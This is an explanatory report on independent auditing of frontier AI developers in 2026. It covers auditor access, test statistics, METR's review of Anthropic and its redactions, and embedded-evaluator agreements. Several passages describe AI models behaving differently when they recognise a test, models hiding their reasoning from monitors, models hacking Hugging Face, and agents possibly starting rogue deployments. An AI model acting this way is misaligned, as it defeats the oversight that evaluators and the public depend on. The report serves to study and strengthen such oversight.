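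Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its users' views. With black-box access, an auditor can compare the answers given to users who call themselves conservative or liberal, but only on questions the auditor thinks to ask. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's activations differ between the two kinds of user. If they don't, that is much stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

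Documentary access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, covers training data, code, internal test results and records of how the company uses the model. These help an auditor decide what to test. For instance, an auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training examples knows to look for that group's biases. Documents are also the main evidence about company practices, but they need explaining. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

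Companies have argued for giving auditors less access. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs (quoted by Casper and colleagues). Cybergenetics made much the same argument about its DNA software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives a more careful defence of black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries provide evidence about the system itself, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since neither paper accepts documents as a replacement for testing, but the two differ in how readily they recommend deeper access.

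In a 2025 contest, researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded and a team with only black-box access failed, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the weights and how much from the data.

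### Trading access against data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tried to separate these influences. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it had, and its size, which stood for the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answers. Higher levels added the model's confidence in each answer, then activations from its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layers nearest the output.

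One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data to have gaps of various sizes. For all but the smallest probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the model's internals cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, and more queries measure those outputs more precisely.

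Another task was to catch a cheating developer, who sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. A probe's score was how often it rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the answers scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. On average, access to the model's confidence added 0.08 to the score, the last hidden layer added 0.06 and the first hidden layer added 0.05. A developer can easily change an answer but would find it harder to fake all the calculations that should have led to it.

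In the third task, probes had to detect lies told by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were trained on replies from models that had sometimes been instructed to deceive. A little internal access helped a lot. Probes trained on 3,000 sample conversations without access to hidden layers scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 conversations and 0.98 using 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing, except on one of the four models.

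The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. Even with the most data and full access to the hidden layers, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model gives a different answer because the user seems to intend harm, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data sometimes made these results worse, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the lies in their training set. An auditor who reported that a detector had found no lies would therefore have to say which kinds of lie it could detect.

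These results are evidence against treating the assurance levels as a single ranking for every question. An auditor with black-box access and many queries might measure unfair pricing very well, while full access to a model would not guarantee that the auditor could detect its dishonest answers. Brundage and colleagues could reply that their levels are for grading conclusions about a whole company, and that much of the gain at higher levels comes from documents, logs and interviews, which Goyal and colleagues did not test. The experiments were also artificial. The first two tasks used tiny models, and the probes were trained on thousands of examples labelled as honest or dishonest, which an auditor of a new frontier model would rarely have.

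### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose that an auditor runs *n* independent tests and the model passes them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 0.1%. The exact formula requires slightly fewer tests. For a detector of AI-written text, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that 2,995 clean tests bring the bound below 0.1%. Drug regulators use the same shortcut, known as the rule of three, for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

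The bound means that if the failure rate were higher than 0.1%, a run of 3,000 tests without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate is below 0.1% with 95% probability. A failure rate of 0.1% may still be unsafe, because a chatbot that answers 10 million requests a day could fail on 10,000 of them. An auditor who wanted to rule out a failure rate above one in a million would need about three million tests without a failure.

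The tests also have to be independent, and the auditor has to fix their number beforehand instead of stopping when the results look good. If 3,000 tests consist of 30 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, the model may respond the same way to every version of a scenario. In the worst case, the auditor has only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is about 10%.

The people or models grading an AI test must also notice the failures. If they miss half of the harmful answers, the upper bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of drug trials that report no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

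Even a perfectly graded set of independent tests measures only the system tested. After the audit, a company may update the model or change the instructions, filters and tools around it. At AAL-2, auditors would therefore compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models to confirm that the models match.

The bound also covers only the kinds of request the auditor sampled. If 2% of real requests are of a kind missing from the tests, such as very long tasks in an uncommon language, the model could fail on all of them, so the upper bound for real use is 2.1%. Deliberate attacks are even harder to account for, because an attacker looks for the rare inputs that make the model fail and then uses them repeatedly.

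### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Krywko reports that in August 2026 the nonprofit AI lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models were more cautious and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, says newer models no longer do this, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

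Monitoring a model in use typically means having another AI model review its actions and written reasoning, to stop it before it does harm. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. It draws on AISI's tests of models before release.

A model may recognise a test without behaving better because of it, but if it does behave better, the effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose a model recognises 90% of an auditor's tests and always behaves well in those. If the auditor runs 3,000 tests and all are clean, only 300 are informative, so the upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognised every test, even a million clean results would provide no evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use.

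Running more tests of the same kind would not solve this. Chiodo wants auditors to sample what a model does when it "doesn't think that you're looking", for example in ordinary use. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real conversations don't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are right, since real conversations show how a model behaves now and artificial tests can show how it might behave in new situations. But the company holds the record of real conversations, so to sample them an auditor needs documentary access as well as permission to query the model.

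### Passing an audit with an altered model

A company can also recognise a test and change its answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) gives an example from advertising. Japanese regulators searched Meta's public library of the adverts on its platforms for scams. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the words and celebrity names the regulators used, run the same searches and deleted the scam adverts that came up. The regulators then saw fewer scams in the library, and Meta did not have to vet all its advertisers.

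A company may need to alter only a few of its model's answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor sends a lending model 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between the two groups' approval rates. The true gap is 6 points. Each altered answer changes one group's rate by half a point, so the company can pass by altering two. If the auditor already knows the model's true answers to 20 of the applications, and the company cannot tell which 20, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of catching at least one of the alterations.

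Godinot and colleagues propose asking the company many more questions and using cryptography to hide which ones count for the audit. A dishonest company would then have to falsify many more answers, so the auditor would be more likely to catch one. The auditor still needs some true answers for comparison. These could come from the company's public service, for example, but only if the company has released the model.

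*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses a company that gives users one model and auditors another. If the auditor knows independently which answers are likely, a set of answers that strays too far from them is a sign of manipulation. This works only if that knowledge is correct and the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects.

White-box access helps less against this kind of switch than Goyal and colleagues' results might suggest. In their simulation, the developer returned the model's response to a different input, so the internal calculations did not match the auditor's query. If a company instead supplies a different model, that model's calculations will match both the query and the answer. The auditor then has to establish that the audited model is the one in use, which is one aim of cryptographic proofs.

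Even an auditor with the training data and code may not detect that a company searched through many versions of a model and presented the one that suited it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares this kind of search with editing a model's parameters by hand. Black-box testing would not reveal the hand edits, but an auditor with both the code and the data would find them. The same access would not reveal the search, because rerunning the code on the data reproduces the chosen model exactly. To detect it, the auditor would also need a plan, registered in advance, of how the company would search for its final model. Without one, a company could describe what it did as a routine "model search" and run little risk of a penalty.

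### Leaks, theft and staff time

Deeper access creates risks for companies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that word probabilities can reveal the size of a model's internal layers, and that activations and gradients might help someone reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Auditors need a version of the model without safeguards to measure the worst it could do, but a dishonest evaluator could misuse that version.

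Many leaks could happen without anyone being dishonest. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rank the threats to remote audits by how much skill and malice each requires of the attacker. The threats range from somebody accidentally publishing an access key to a government's hackers breaking into the auditor's systems to steal model weights. METR's two security incidents in 2026, a stolen key and an entry point exposed by mistake, were nearer the careless end of this range.

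The proposed safeguards mostly let auditors use secret material without taking it away. An auditor can practise on a mock model, then have the company run the analyses on its own servers and return only the results. This gives the auditor most of the benefits of white-box access without a copy of the weights. An auditor could still combine some results to reconstruct weights, and Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. Secure enclaves could hide both the model and the tests, though in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of trials only on small systems not in commercial use.

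Charnock and colleagues also list ordinary precautions from other industries, including temporary accounts, logs of everything an auditor opens, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. Companies already trust their own staff with the same secrets under similar agreements. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to rivals, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. The comparison with employees is a good answer to worries about know-how but a much weaker one to worries about weights, because every additional person who can copy the weights gives thieves another target.

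Deeper audits also take up company time. Staff have to set up the safeguards, answer questions and supervise access, and a longer audit can delay a release. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time evaluators can run existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. The company would save some time by appointing one employee to deal with the evaluators and agreeing on standard terms beforehand. During a longer audit, the company may also change the model so much that the evaluators end up testing an outdated version.

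Tlaie and Farrell consider work at the company's premises the most secure arrangement, but they expect governments to resist inspectors from abroad. Working on site does not guarantee deep access. In 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

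## METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic and its redactions

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with much broader access than the investigators had in their six days at OpenAI. It had already reviewed Anthropic's safety reports several times. Anthropic withheld little from the public in the earliest of those reviews, but by the latest it was withholding most of the evidence that METR thought mattered.

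### Small redactions in 2025

For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage, METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team that stress-tests the company's safety arguments, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomy. METR also interviewed key employees and sent the company a checklist of assumptions its own opinion would depend on. It published the checklist but could not publish the answers. In follow-up questions, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

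Anthropic then asked METR to publicly describe the scope of the redactions and say whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with the report. The redactions were small and covered details of how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and the progress of some internal research. Anthropic marked each one in the text, and METR, which had both versions, could confirm that nothing else was missing. METR found the redactions justified on balance, because the details could have helped competitors and would have added little to public understanding.

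Some of the redacted details did matter to METR's opinion. Anthropic claimed that the risk was low for both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and METR agreed partly because of redacted information about how the two models differed. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this material, and the published report says that Anthropic gave METR some details of the difference and an estimate of how much more "effective compute" went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. (Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power.) Readers know what kind of evidence METR relied on, but they have to trust METR's judgement that it was good enough.

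METR also published its disagreements. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought this argument was too vague about which tasks counted, and pointed out that the model might in theory act on bad motives by "instinct", without this being obvious from the tests. A draft of the review listed 23 issues with the report. Anthropic dealt with many of them before the final version, which listed 12, including some new ones. Private review evidently improved the public document.

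METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) followed the same pattern for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again read the unredacted text and thought Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly on the whole.

### Evidence left out of the February 2026 report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's review, published in May, found that the staff survey behind this claim was weak and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found that the argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all the research by itself.

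METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The tests are the better reason, because a model that began to automate AI research would probably do so first inside the company that built it, where outsiders might not hear of it for months.

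This time Anthropic marked no redactions for METR to comment on. It had summarised the non-public evidence or left it out, and METR did not consider whether it was right to do so. Readers can see that something is missing when a passage is blacked out, but not when a company simply summarises or omits its confidential evidence. A law like California's, which makes developers describe and justify each redaction, may not cover evidence that was never in the document.

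### The Frontier Risk Report and silent withdrawal

METR's Frontier Risk Report, also from May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and see the model's unedited written reasoning, and described how its staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in February and March could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

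METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could use. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit its reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

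However, any company could leave the project silently until it approved the use of its information. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so this option could have made the industry look safer than it was. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another joined and left. Readers of KPMG's report on Wirecard could at least see which records the company had failed to supply.

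METR is unusually frank about the other compromises it made. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed these redactions only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It generally contested redactions only if they seemed important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explains that it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, but says that the project "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

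### Eleven weeks of access

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026, and METR reviewed two sections of it. Its review of the section on automated research was part of a much larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, which ran from August 12 to October 29. METR published the results on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around 15 interviews with Anthropic employees.

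Besides the training metrics and test scores, Anthropic gave METR figures on its headcount and its staff's use of AI, its own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts of a future model's performance. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

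METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR relies on donations and accepts no fees from any company it evaluates. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It therefore doesn't face the kind of pressure that Enron's fees put on Arthur Andersen, but it still needs companies to give it access. During the investigation, METR also published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's new model, and a review of another section of the August report. A serious quarrel could have put work of this kind at risk.

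### The estimate of "around twice the rate"

METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, have clear instructions and results that can be graded. The finding is much weaker evidence about open-ended work, like deciding which experiment to try next. Most, but not all, of the METR staff involved agreed on the estimate.

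The main public evidence for it is an index called the AECI. This is Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI, and it combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent rate of progress ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
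| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models to include. The result also depends on how much harder some tasks are than others. A model that goes from solving half of a test to solving nearly all of it has improved a lot if the remaining questions were far harder than the rest, and only a little if they weren't. METR tried different assumptions about this, which gave the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

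The earlier rate matters as much as the recent one. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. METR raised the possibility that Anthropic had been going through a slow patch before then. Measured against a normal pace of, say, 12 points a year, the ratio would be only about 1.6. The ratio for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress. METR's alternative explanation is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

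Mowshowitz points out that, with only the public models, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace. The scores of newer, unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible and raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9. METR dated these models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them.

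But METR got those scores from Anthropic and did not rerun the tests. It was in much the same position as KPMG, which could check Wirecard's transaction records against other records from Wirecard. There is no particular reason to think that Anthropic altered the scores. A second evaluator with access to the models could rule this out with fairly little work by repeating a sample of the tests.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

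METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It also thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Staff gave METR conflicting accounts. One researcher said that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, which discouraged some experiments, and that with AI they now tested many more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to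 wait a week for the results, so the company as a whole would speed up by much less than 12 times.

Outsiders can assess the acceleration itself more easily than whether AI caused it, because they cannot see some of the evidence METR used to choose between the explanations. According to Mowshowitz, though, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read their own expectations into ambiguous data.

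### What Anthropic removed

In 2025, Anthropic redacted its own report and asked METR for its opinion of the redactions. In November 2026, Anthropic exercised its right to redact METR's text as well, and METR disclosed this to readers, as it was entitled to do. METR could state its main conclusions freely but had to omit most of its best evidence, which Anthropic said could help rival developers move faster.

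METR's report includes a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR says that this table and notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions. The table is a clear improvement on the Frontier Risk Report. Readers can use it to see what important evidence was withheld, and a regulator or legislator can use it as a list of things to ask for, but it does not allow readers to check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly.

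The redactions affected some findings much more than others. Outsiders can criticise METR's analysis of the index because METR published the estimates and the main assumptions. They can do little to assess its view that no bottleneck or sharp fall in returns stood in the way of further acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers do not know which ones METR considered or how it ruled them out. The finding is only as reliable as METR's search for such obstacles, and it is among the most alarming in the report because it bears on how fast AI could advance.

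METR's overall estimate rests partly on evidence that it cannot show, so a critic who found a serious mistake in the index analysis would weaken the estimate without refuting it. METR could honestly reply that its other evidence pointed the same way, and nobody outside the two organisations could check. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasons for the redactions. It wrote, as Brinsa quotes it, that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

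### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR read both versions of the August risk report, so its review of the section on automated research can show what a reader of the public version would have missed. The 186-page report covered February to July 2026. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to a commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One reason was that its models now did so well on its best tests that the results were no longer informative.

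In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators put the speed-up at 1.97. METR thought that calling this roughly 2 would have informed readers better than calling it less than 2.

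A reader of the public version would have mistakenly thought that Anthropic had ruled out a twofold speed-up, when the company privately considered it plausible. The reader would also have mistakenly thought that the true figure might be well short of 2, since "not yet by a factor of 2" describes 1.3 as well as 1.97. These mistakes matter because METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and a reader who took the public sentence as a firm denial would have had little reason to suspect this.

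The public sentence may have been true. It matched Anthropic's central estimate, and it made a slightly different comparison from METR's headline figure. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic was comparing the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. METR's "twice the rate" compares recent progress with past progress, and some of the increase could come from hiring. Suppose that progress has doubled, that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and that the contributions simply add together. Without AI, progress would then be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be multiplying it by about 1.7. This rough arithmetic uses uncertain figures and ignores any help that AI was already giving in the earlier period, but it shows that both statements could be true.

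Trade secrecy is a poor excuse for the vaguer wording, because knowing that the speed-up might exceed 2 would not tell a rival how to achieve it. Anthropic evidently came to agree, since in November it let METR publish the private wording, which it had the right to remove. By then the public sentence had gone uncorrected for nearly twelve weeks. The error came to light only because an evaluator had both versions and was free to compare them in public.

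### Reactions and Parliament's request

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling models safely, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds and because the details could help rivals speed up. His agreement is some evidence that METR read the data correctly, since he can see all of it. It would be stronger evidence if the conclusions went against the company's interest. As Chan and Huamani note, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may well welcome the news that a company's products are improving twice as fast.

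Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had not worked on the assessment, read it alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

The first formal request for the full report came from the British Parliament. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had been looking into AI safety since at least September, when its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) announced a hearing on AI security. On November 27, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. He asked her to supply the complete report by December 4 or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety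 Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the full report or the missing information. She gave the same reason for all the redactions, which was that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

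Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument. The committee does not build AI models, so Anthropic's stated reason applies to it only if the material leaks. That risk is real and would grow if legislatures in several countries asked for copies. Members of Parliament may also struggle to interpret evidence that left METR's own researchers uncertain. Both concerns are reasons to choose the readers carefully. The UK government's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the security of its models and employs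 people who could follow the technical details. Its staff could read the full report and tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. Neither side's letters of December 4 mention this option.

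## Agreements between AI companies and outside evaluators in 2026

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could keep METR's best evidence from the public. No US law yet in force requires outside audits of frontier models, so private agreements determine what an evaluator may see and publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators deep access and independence, and spent the autumn negotiating what this meant in practice.

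### The September promises

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". The article also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" to its internal systems, soon after details emerged of how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face.

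An evaluator's access to information is separate from its right to publish. An evaluator could read all of a company's files without being allowed to publish anything about them, and one that is free to publish may not have seen anything worth publishing.

The case for employee-like access is strong. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that a model could do serious harm inside the company before anyone outside has used it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on how the company behaves,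 such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use, and nobody can learn this by testing the model alone.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends that evaluators inside a company examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its AI agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether its models pursue the goals their developers intended. It also recommends that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

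OpenAI published its own policy on September 22. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants outsiders to assess its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards a model for deception. They would also try to break the safeguards that stop people from using a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

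Under the same policy, the developer gets time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them, and can request redactions. Pymetrics's contract with Northeastern University included a similar 30-day period. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. It is harder to justify for a finding about the company's conduct, such as a skipped safety review, because nobody can exploit that finding and the company cannot undo what it did.

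### The dispute over publication

On October 13, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Another person, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, said that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk, and that this had led to arguments and redactions.

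All three spoke anonymously, but published documents support part of their account. A week later, METR released *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR had agreed to write this review of the August report before Anthropic announced its new policy. The review disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

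A veto can do harm even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator who knows about it may soften a criticism in advance. Readers also cannot tell how many reviews a company has blocked. METR expected different terms for future work.

Anthropic announced its new policy on October 15, two days after the Reuters article. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR's evaluators may publish their conclusions about the safety of Claude without a company veto. Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. In November, after announcing its own agreements, OpenAI responded to its critics, telling NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that evaluations of this kind had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships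 with the evaluators over time.

Both companies gave up control over evaluators' conclusions but kept much of their control over what evidence could be published. If an evaluator found that a company's monitoring missed four of ten staged attacks because it never read the output of one tool, the company could let the evaluator publish that the monitoring has important weaknesses but redact the numbers and the reason. Readers could not then tell whether the weakness was serious or whether the company had fixed it. Amodei's promise was about "key findings", so a company could do this and still claim to have kept it. METR's November assessment followed this pattern, with freely stated conclusions and mostly redacted evidence.

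### Anthropic's agreements

METR's team at Anthropic has six members. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic supplies their computers and workspace. METR takes no fees from the companies it evaluates and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

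Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

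*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat supports this view, since paying auditors from a central fund was one of the changes that made them more honest. In October, Anthropic listed independence among its criteria for evaluators, meaning partly that they should own no shares in Anthropic. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but that does not guarantee its independence, since Arthur Andersen was big enough too. Anthropic counts Accenture's experience in helping businesses and governments adopt AI as an advantage, but this work also gives Accenture a commercial reason to want customers to trust AI products.

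Anthropic is also working with SecureBio as an evaluator, but did not give the terms. It is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which would be an unusual choice because it was the victim of the year's best-known AI security incident and so has more reason than most evaluators to be strict.

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

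Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to train and control them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the two organisations have worked together before, including on training meant to stop models from scheming against their developers.

**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's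 refusal suggests independence, but work done mainly for OpenAI's own researchers is closer to consulting than to an audit.

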